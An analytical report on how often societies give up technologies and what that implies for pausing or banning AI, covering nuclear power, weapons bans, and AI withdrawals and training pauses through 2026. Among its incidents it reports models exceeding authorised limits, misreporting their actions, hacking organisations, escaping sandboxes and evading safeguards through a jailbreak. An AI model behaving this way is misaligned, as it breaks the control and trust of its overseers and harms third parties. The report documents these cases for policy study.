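| Steam, electricity and computing only | 0 | 20% | 63% |
| All 24, counting the Greek loss of writing | 1 | 7.7% | 18.3% |
| All 24, also counting the loss of the wheel | 2 | 11.5% | 24.0% |

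The list of 15 leaves out nanotechnology, the five technologies that were replaced by successors, and three ways of organising production (the factory system, mass production and lean production). The list of three reflects a stricter view, described by Bekar and colleagues, that there have been only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution. So few cases are compatible with almost any view about reversal.

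The last two rows count a technology as reversed if any one region lost it, even though most of the technologies were used in many regions. If each of the 24 had spread to ten regions, a number made up for illustration, two losses would be less than 1% of the 240 cases. The region that lost the wheel also replaced it with something else.

### The rate per year

The 3.8% estimate combines about 10,000 years of farming with about 30 years of the Internet, so a yearly rate is more useful for a forecast. Suppose every technology in common use has the same small chance, λ, of beginning a strict reversal in any given year. If the technologies' years of use add up to T, the chance of seeing no reversals is about e^(−λT). This equals 5% when λ = (ln 20)/T, or roughly 3/T.

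For the 13 technologies from the factory system to the Internet, the dates in the table give a T of 1,241 years up to 2026, including 206 from the factory system and 100 from the steam engine. This makes the upper bound 0.24% a year, or about 6% over 25 years. Earlier starting dates would increase T, but even a T of 1,500 years would only lower the bound to 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

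A strict reversal takes 25 years to confirm, so it may be fairer to stop counting in 2001. That leaves 966 years and raises the bound to 0.31% a year, or 7.5% over 25 years. The dates are also somewhat arbitrary. Jovanovic and Rousseau dated the era of electricity from 1894 to 1930, but Bekar and colleagues objected that any end date must still be well in the future.

Adding the older technologies, including 10,000 years of farming, would bring T to nearly 50,000 years and cut the upper bound to about 0.15% over 25 years. That figure would be falsely precise, because it assumes that a new technology is as likely to be reversed as one that people have relied on for millennia. A technology is probably easiest to give up before firms and households have reorganised around it. For a young technology, a better guide is the record of modern technologies in their first 25 years of common use. None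 of the 13 began a strict reversal in that period, which gives an upper bound of 21%.

### How the list shapes the result

*Economic Transformations* set out to explain how the West became rich, so Lipsey and colleagues had no reason to include technologies that spread and then disappeared. Researchers outside economics may neglect such technologies too. The essay collection *Technologies in Decline* argues that research has a general "innovation bias" because modern societies embrace technology as a means of progress, and it calls for more study of how technologies decline. If historians had overlooked three strict reversals, the count would be three out of 27 and the rule of succession would give 14%.

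The choice of entries can also lower the estimate. In a review of *Economic Transformations*, Mokyr (2006) asked why the list included the wheel and the engine but not the pulley, the lever or the ball bearing. He also doubted whether factory production is a technique at all. Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, counted vaccines, plant breeding and nuclear power. People still use Mokyr's three omissions and Ruttan's three technologies, so adding all six would give zero reversals out of 30 and an estimate of 3.1%. Including nuclear power would matter far more in a count by country than in a worldwide count, because several countries have closed all their reactors while world nuclear output has reached a record.

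The classification also depends on how broadly each entry is defined. Foundries almost certainly cast more bronze today than in the Bronze Age, so bronze counts as replaced only if the entry means bronze tools and weapons. Waterwheels have nearly disappeared, but hydroelectric turbines get far more power from rivers than waterwheels ever did. Broader definitions would move both to the "still in use" group. The number of strict reversals would stay at zero, but the list would include fewer technologies that people stopped using.

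The 24 technologies are also linked, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent cases would. If they provided only as much evidence as eight independent cases, the rule of succession would give 10% and the upper bound would be 31%.

Finally, some early losses may have left no trace. Much of the evidence about the ancient world is written, so a region that lost writing also stopped producing records. Greece may not have been the only one. The people of the Indus valley stopped using their script after about 1900 BC, although scholars dispute whether its undeciphered signs were full writing. Such gaps make the regional count less reliable than the worldwide one, because archaeologists would be very unlikely to miss a century in which nobody in the world smelted metal.

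These problems mostly suggest that 3.8% is too precise, not that it is far too low. The record is good evidence that strict worldwide reversal is rare among technologies already central to an economy, but much weaker evidence about technologies that had not yet become central but looked likely to.

### Maas's survey of restraint

Other researchers have deliberately looked for technologies that people held back. Maas, the legal scholar who counted abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, has collected "about 160 candidate cases" of delay, restraint or abandonment after development, though he noted that many still needed much further analysis.

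*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some technologies that people were slow to develop or did not pursue. Weavers worked for about 5,000 years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, in 1733. Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. A Soviet committee stopped an early plan for a national computer network. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States dropped plans for cruise missiles with nuclear engines.

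Most of these technologies were never deployed or were invented late. Hardly any of the abandoned technologies that Maas named had users outside an army or a research programme, so stopping them inconvenienced few people. The electric car is one of the few that had already spread, and Maas says it had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s. He attributed its decline to drivers preferring petrol cars because they seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. Batteries then also stored little energy for their weight, which seems a simpler explanation. In either case, drivers switched to another kind of car, so this was a replacement, and electric cars have since returned.

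Other entries are hard to classify. Maas included a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, although Japanese villagers kept thousands of guns. He also listed the American military's Vietnam-era weather control programmes, which treaties ended. The main technique was cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles into clouds to make rain. After a long public outcry, the US government cut its funding for the technique and by 2000 was spending barely a million dollars a year on it, according to Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*. But preliminary results from the researcher Zahar Koretsky suggested that the cuts had little effect on small-scale seeding to prevent droughts. Cloud seeding could therefore count as abandoned, restricted or still in use, depending on whose use we measure.

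Maas argued that surveys like his undercount restraint. People remember frightening new weapons and failed treaties better than weapons that nobody built. Some decisions to hold back left no public record. Even when records survive, historians may assume that a project stopped because it would never have worked, when officials were worried about its risks or about breaking a treaty.

He is probably right that many cases are missing, but this does not show that restraint was common. We would also need to know how many technologies people seriously considered, and projects that failed for ordinary technical reasons leave poor records too. For example, 160 cases of restraint would be 10% of 1,600 technologies considered, but 1% of 16,000. Finding more unbuilt technologies would increase both the number of restraint cases and the total considered, so the share could rise or fall.

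Many of the projects may also have been bad ideas. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles made them unnecessary. Maas accepted that people dropped some projects because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He blamed political instability, infighting or diplomatic bargaining for the end of others, and found genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". So the survey shows that technologies which once looked inevitable often fail to arrive, but it is much weaker evidence of how often people turn down a technology they know would be useful.

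### Geoengineering and human challenge trials

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that somebody could have expected to gain a lot from but did not pursue because of harms to others or ethical concerns. Its researchers choose promising examples to study, so the project cannot produce a rate either. They have investigated three cases, including nuclear power, and have a longer list of plausible cases they have not investigated, including airships, fracking and nanotechnology. Nanotechnology is therefore both one of the 24 general-purpose technologies and one that people may have resisted.

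AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines a form of geoengineering that no country has tried, in which aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects, such as less solar power and possibly poorer harvests, might cost up to another $100 billion a year.

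Opponents stopped geoengineering at the research stage. Before 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, the number rose to more than 50 by 2009. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so funding was scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Governments therefore had no field evidence that the method was safe, which gave them a reason not to use it.

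The worldwide benefit overstates the incentive that any single actor had to use the method. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain a net $10 billion or so a year, at most a hundredth of the worldwide figure. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less, and an oil company might lose customers in a backlash. A country can also wait, because the particles would start to cool the planet within months or years. AI Impacts found it unsurprising that nobody had used the method yet, since warming has not so far been very costly, but thought the lack of research was harder to explain. Governments may reconsider as those costs grow. Advocates increasingly present geoengineering as a possible emergency remedy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025).

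In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. This can produce results sooner than an ordinary trial, in which researchers have to wait for enough participants to catch the disease naturally. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 pathogens, so the practice is restricted rather than unused. Ethics committees have limited it, partly because of past scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

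Nobody ran a challenge trial for COVID-19 until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that faster use of challenge trials could have made vaccines available a few months earlier, saving trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or even millions of lives.

Some specialists doubt that challenge trials would have helped so much. The virus was so common that American researchers could run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine, the infectious disease specialist Kirsten Lyke told Undark (*Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*). Challenge trials usually have fewer than 100 participants, and one published in 2022 had only 36, all young and healthy. Researchers can learn little from such a group about rare side effects or how well a vaccine protects older people.

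It is also unclear whether the vaccine makers had much to gain. AI Impacts notes that demand was not changing quickly, so Pfizer or Moderna might have sold about as many doses two months later. Both cases show that scientists and ethics committees can hold back a technology with large potential benefits for society, but neither involved a company or government giving up large profits it was already earning.

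### Rates at different scales

The table shows the count of general-purpose technologies alongside the earlier counts of reactor closures and weapons bans. The percentages are observed shares, not adjusted using the rule of succession.

| What people gave up or restricted | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose technology, worldwide, with no adequate substitute | 0 of 24 technologies | 0% |
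| A general-purpose technology, in at least one large region | 2 of 24 technologies | 8% |
| All commercial nuclear power in a country, mainly because of domestic politics | 3 of 36 countries | 8% |
| All commercial nuclear power in a country, for any reason | 5 of 36 countries | 14% |
| A weapon, or a use of it, that was already widespread when the attempt began | 5 of 16 attempts | 31% |
| Any weapon, or a use of it, including new and rare ones | 25 of 41 attempts | 61% |
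| Technologies in Maas's survey | About 160 of an unknown number | Unknown |

Reversal looks more common as the scope narrows, partly because the rows cover different kinds of cases. The weapons rows include only cases in which somebody tried to impose a limit. The row for general-purpose technologies includes all 24, most of which nobody ever seriously tried to abolish worldwide. If governments tried to ban one widely used technology in ten (an invented figure) and 31% of those attempts succeeded, they would remove only about 3% of such technologies. Governments that decide to act may therefore have a fair chance of success even if the overall rate of reversal is low. But the attempts that succeeded against widespread weapons targeted ones that armies could fight without.

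## Withdrawals, pauses and bans of AI so far

Companies and governments have withdrawn AI systems many times, but usually only for a few weeks, or only for one product or use. The first big retreat was by companies that had bought expert systems in the 1980s. These programs applied rules that engineers had written down after interviewing specialists. One of the best known, XCON, checked customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and reportedly saved the computer maker tens of millions of dollars a year.

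Many expert systems ran on expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same software for much less. Companies then lost interest in many of the expert systems too, because their rules were costly to keep up to date and often failed on cases nobody had foreseen.

The Lisp machines were clearly replaced. The software is harder to classify. Some firms went back to relying on their staff's judgement, which looks more like a reversal. But banks and insurers still use rule-based programs, though few people now call them AI. Without a good count of users before and after the collapse, nobody can say whether use fell by half.

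In 2023 Italy became the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On 31 March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for using the data in training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off Italian users, then restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

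The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's block on ChatGPT to measure how much programmers relied on it. They first compared the output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools that get round internet blocks. A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so neither result is a good guide to how a block would affect programmers now.

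### Models withdrawn or never released

Anthropic launched its AI models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed emergency export controls on both, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone, as Financial Express reported in *Fable 5 is back*.

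The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added a filter that detects requests linked to the jailbreak and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but had left Fable 5 unchanged. The company said the filter stopped the technique in more than 99% of tests, though it also blocked some legitimate programming requests. Mythos 5, which is better at exploiting software flaws, came back only for a limited number of vetted American organisations.

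Anthropic objected that several other models could find the same software flaws, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It argued that companies could hardly release advanced models if every narrow jailbreak led to a withdrawal. Most customers probably lost little during the suspension, since they could use a similar model instead. The case shows that a government can take a leading model offline worldwide almost at once when a single company controls access to it, but it is much weaker evidence that a government could make people do without AI.

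OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had used it. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 and expected it to need less human help than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out a few weeks earlier (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed the cancellation and gave no new date. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, and had not always told users accurately what it had done (Mediafax, *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*). Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra.

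Users sometimes object when a company replaces a model with a newer one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users had grown attached to the older model's manner and complained, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

### Pauses in training

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had slowed the training of its most advanced models. Its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test the month before, and there were early signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company's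 largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI used the pause to isolate its training systems from the internet and to monitor its models more closely. The new monitoring continued after training resumed and used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

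The public learned only on 23 October that training had resumed. A day earlier, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

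In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, one of several such incidents listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A month later, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next model, the first main stage of training, from November to January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution and said no particular safety or security problem had prompted it. Technical staff would move to safety projects, and the company would set up computing systems that better protect its models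 from theft. According to Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

| What stopped | Who decided | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Italy's data protection authority | Four weeks in 2023 | Returned with privacy changes |
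| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, after a US government order | 19 days in June and July 2026 | Returned with a new filter |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for release | OpenAI | Two weeks, announced in August 2026 | Resumed |
| Training of OpenAI's most advanced models | OpenAI | 11 days in September 2026 | Resumed with tighter security |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Since September 2026 | No new date given |
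| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks from November 2026 | Due to start in January 2027 |

The four suspensions in the table that have ended each lasted four weeks or less. Each time, the company restarted after dealing with a particular fault or complaint, and neither company had intended to give up the technology. A fault that nobody knew how to fix would be a harder test of a company's willingness to keep a system suspended.

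Outsiders can check some of these stoppages more easily than others. Customers noticed at once when Fable 5 disappeared, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell when the company planned to start a training run or when it actually starts one. A critical Tech Trenches blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, makes this objection and adds that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also points out that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed on the stock market.

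According to the same post, Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. This makes the November announcement less new but the delay more credible, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7% but notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so it is unclear what investors thought of the delay.

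### Promises to pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause.

Anthropic committed that September, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and removed that commitment. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Dafoe's argument about states, because a company that pauses alone may lose ground to those that continue.

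By the autumn, Anthropic was asking the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI capabilities were advancing too fast for work on their risks to keep up. In November he proposed a law that would require outside testing and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a small version of this limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. Tech Trenches notes that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

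In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he thought it could be built safely and would bring great benefits.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed the next day. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

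Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take to make very powerful AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Both consider competition with China a serious constraint. Their proposals mainly address how fast companies develop new models, so even a successful slowdown could leave today's systems in use.

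### Bans on particular uses

The European Union's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since February 2025. The banned uses include social scoring (rating people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment), building face databases from pictures scraped indiscriminately from the internet, and most systems that infer workers' or pupils' emotions. Police may not use real-time facial recognition in public, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

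Some of these bans removed little that was in use. Social scoring of the kind the law describes was rare in Europe, so banning it mostly prevented future use. But companies were already selling emotion-recognition software and searches of scraped photographs. According to the National Law Review, in 2026 the EU added a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery, and in the same law postponed many duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. Lawmakers were evidently more willing to ban a few harmful uses than to impose duties on many useful ones.

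In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. More than a dozen places followed, including Boston and Portland, Oregon. Several later allowed some use again. New Orleans introduced a ban in December 2020, then let its police use facial recognition for violent crimes from 2022, after murders rose. Virginia stopped most local police forces from using it in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later.

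San Francisco has kept its ban, but a local ban is easy to get round. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The bans probably reduced the use of facial recognition in these cities without ending it.

Facebook gave up facial recognition on a much larger scale. More than a third of its daily users had turned on a feature that recognised them in photographs. In November 2021, citing public concern and unclear regulation, the company said it would shut the feature down and delete the face data of more than a billion people. Three years later, its parent company, Meta, began testing facial recognition again for two narrower purposes, spotting advertisements that misused celebrities' faces and helping people recover their accounts. Photo tagging was convenient but not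 essential, so the company could drop it without losing many users.

China has restricted AI services that people may miss more, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners. Its rules on services that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the humanlike agents that customers could design. Both companies still offer ordinary AI assistants. It is too early to tell whether users will move to foreign or unofficial services, as some Italians tried to do in 2023.

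### Abandoned projects and rising use

Most firms that drop AI projects do so without a government order. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 companies in North America and Europe, S&P Global Market Intelligence found that 42% had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The average company had scrapped 46% of its trial projects before putting them into regular use.

Companies seldom announce that they have abandoned an AI system, so public cases give a skewed picture of the reasons. A study of 40 publicly known cases dealt mainly with systems abandoned because of actual or potential harm. A later paper, *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), reviewed a wider literature, then compared the reasons it gave with cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. The paper grouped the reasons under six headings, including ethical concerns,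 resource constraints and legal worries, and found that firms often abandoned systems for reasons unrelated to ethics. The literature it reviewed mentions many ordinary obstacles, such as too little data, high maintenance costs and managers who lost interest.

A company can also drop an AI project without giving up AI. McDonald's tested automated order-taking with IBM at more than 100 American drive-throughs and ended the trial in 2024, but said it still expected to use voice ordering in future. The Swedish payments company Klarna began hiring people for customer service again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, but its chatbot continued to answer most enquiries.

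Total use has grown despite the abandoned projects. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025, 800 million that October and more than 900 million in February 2026. The US Census Bureau found that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. But in the summer of 2025, the share of large firms reporting AI use fell from about 14% to 12% on an older, narrower version of the question.

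AI use can rise even when many projects fail. Suppose a firm with no AI tools tries ten and scraps five. Half its projects have failed, but it now uses five more tools. The S&P figures therefore suggest that firms find many AI projects disappointing, and perhaps that they start too many, rather than that they are turning away from AI. The Census series is better for detecting a reversal, because it would fall if more firms stopped using AI than started.

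It will be a long time before anyone can identify a strict reversal of generative AI. Public use grew quickly only after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and even if it halved in 2027, it would have to stay down until 2052 to qualify. Political opposition can also take decades to have its full effect, as it did with German nuclear power.

Four years without a reversal are almost no evidence of how likely one is. The same calculation as for the 24 technologies gives an upper bound of 53% on the yearly chance of a reversal. The individual cases are more informative, but in nearly all of them people still had another model or another way to do the job. No government has yet tried to take generative AI as a whole away from the firms and households that use it.

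## Which features of AI would make a reversal easier or harder

A government that tried to take AI away would find it easier to stop new models from being trained than to stop existing ones from being used. Training a new model takes a building full of specialised chips, which is hard to hide, but a finished model is a file that anyone with a copy and a few of those chips can run. The table compares AI with earlier cases on six features that seem to have affected how those cases turned out.

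| Feature | Where it made reversal easier | Where it made reversal harder | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Nuclear power: gas, coal and imports could replace it | Electricity: nothing else can run a computer | People or older software can do most single tasks, but more slowly or at higher cost |
| Number of suppliers | CFCs: a few large chemical firms made most of them | Japanese guns: local smiths took over when the main makers could not sell | A few firms make the advanced chips, but anyone can download some models |
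| Ease of detection | Leaded petrol: a simple test at the pump | Biological weapons: the same fermenters make vaccines | Large data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
| Value to rivals | Printing: Ottoman armies lost little without it | Landmines: Russia's neighbours wanted them back | High for both companies and armies |
| Dependence of users | Facebook's photo tagging: convenient but not essential | Armenia's reactor: reopened after years of power shortages | Still shallow in many workplaces, but growing |
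| Copying | Nuclear weapons: scarce materials and unwritten skills | Textile machines: smugglers took them abroad | Advanced chips are very hard to copy, and finished models are easy |

AI has better substitutes than one would expect for a general-purpose technology. A few years ago, people did nearly all the office work that AI does now, and most of them still know how. A hospital that lost its dictation software could go back to typing notes, whereas it could hardly treat anyone without electricity. But fewer people will be able to do the work without AI if, for example, firms stop hiring junior programmers because models write the code.

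AI's value to competing companies makes a reversal harder. AI Impacts expects companies to keep more of the value created by AI than they could with nuclear power or geoengineering. AI companies would therefore have more to lose from a ban and more money to fight it.

### What inspectors could count

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, so he has a reason to stress how soon governments might lose that ability.

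Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, but running it takes only a few. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights. For the leading models that anyone can download, the weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Chips are much easier to control than weights. A handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and they rely on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print circuits. New ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in a fairly small number of large data centres. Tracking new chips as they leave the factory would be easier than finding those already sold, especially if they were smuggled without records.

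Nobody knows how to prove that a model no longer exists. Developers spread copies of the weights across many chips during training and save more as they go. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival government that it had. Chemical weapons inspectors also worry about secret stocks, but they can at least watch workers destroy the stocks a country has declared. Deleting copies of a model achieves nothing if even one remains.

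Barnett therefore concentrates on training. He describes an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient. People could keep using existing models unless those models were dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe or help build something that could. Such an agreement would mostly be a case of non-deployment.

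Its main weakness is that the same abilities need less computing power every year. Barnett cites estimates that efficiency gains divide the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by somewhere between 3 and 60 a year. If a model needs N chips today and yearly gains divide that number by g, the time until n chips are enough is

t = ln(N/n) / ln g.

Going from 100,000 chips to eight, about the number in one AI server, would take 8.6 years if g is 3 and 2.3 years if g is 60. This assumes that training takes just as long on the smaller machine and that progress continues at the same rate, though limits on research would probably slow it. Even if g is 3, a rule that covers only large data centres could become useless within a decade, well short of the 25 years that a strict reversal requires.

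### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible, and rates how difficult each would be to undo. The ratings are his own judgements, and he does not attach probabilities to them.

He considers five almost impossible to reverse:

- continued gains in training efficiency
- new methods that need much less computing power to train, or that make models more capable by running them for longer
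- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of models that can survive and spread without human help

Six possible developments would be difficult to reverse. Governments could lose track of existing chips or of new chip production, developers could learn to train large models across many small sites, and limits on research could fail. Society could also come to depend on AI, and power could spread among more countries, all of which would have to agree to a reversal.

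The remaining four problems are reversible. Someone might find a way to evade chip monitoring, AI companies might gain too much political influence, and states might refuse inspections or fail to deter violations.

Three of the four reversible problems are political, while all five of the nearly permanent ones concern knowledge or software. Political positions can change, as they did on nuclear power in Taiwan and Italy.

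Barnett recognises that countries may refuse to open military data centres to foreign inspectors, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. If nobody trusted the monitoring of chips, governments could switch the chips off and let rivals check, but they would then lose the use of existing models too. A limit on new models would become much more expensive and much closer to a real reversal.

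Barnett's conclusion also depends on how much risk a government will accept, and he admits that his measures are less useful to governments that will accept more. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous even if its only danger is that it could be modified to help build a harmful one, so by his definition governments could lose the option earlier than most people would expect. He recommends acting early because nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. This is a better argument for cheap precautions, such as keeping track of chips, than for expensive ones.

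### Whether AI resembles nuclear technology

Many proposals to control chips borrow from the control of uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to these works, both technologies can do great good and great harm, and powerful states compete over them. The works also describe large differences. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced wide agreement about its danger. Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and nothing in nuclear history corresponds to the release of a finished model.

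Some of the writers Hatz reviewed think software is too hard to inspect, while others think the problem is manageable if inspectors check chips instead. She concluded that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her selection favours this modest conclusion, because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. People who reject the comparison altogether are therefore probably under-represented.

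The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. On that precedent, the United States and China might find it easier to agree to keep advanced AI from others than to give it up themselves.

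Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology also depend on which part of nuclear history people choose. Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but has not prevented it. They argued that AI offers far more economic value than reactors, and perhaps an overwhelming military advantage.

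They considered limits on large training runs, bans on unsupervised AI in places such as courts and hospitals, and copyright rules that would keep data out of training. They thought governments could enforce limits on the largest runs for some time. But the human brain shows that human-level intelligence needs no more energy or data than one person uses. If training ever needed so little energy and data, a government would have to watch almost everyone to enforce a ban.

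Erdil and Besiroglu judged it unlikely that regulation would prevent "explosive growth", by which they meant world output rising by at least 30% in a year. Whether people will keep using AI is a different question, because a government could ban several uses without preventing such growth, and offices everywhere could keep using AI even if growth never became that fast. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledged that few if any past technologies could have raised output tenfold, so history gives limited support to any forecast about a technology that could.

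AI Impacts takes a position between these views. Nuclear power will be a fairly good guide if powerful AI continues to need large facilities and easily tracked equipment, but a much worse one if people can build powerful AI with ordinary hardware. Even a large facility's purpose can be unclear. Nobody mistakes a nuclear reactor under construction for something else, but a data centre that is training an AI model may look just like one that is updating a search engine.

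### Whether ordinary regulation could slow AI

Jeffrey Heninger, who researched nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials for AI Impacts, thinks existing institutions could plausibly stop progress in AI much as they stopped the expansion of American nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth. Heninger blamed regulation for the shortfall and noted that the rest of the economy kept growing. He was responding to people who feared that only a global police state could enforce a long ban on AI.

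Heninger argued that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread. New technologies tend to come from a few cities with unusual concentrations of skill and money, and if regulation ruins one of these cities, the work doesn't simply move abroad. He also expected researchers and investors to leave AI during a long pause. That would slow the efficiency gains that could make limits on chips less effective, though nobody has tested by how much.

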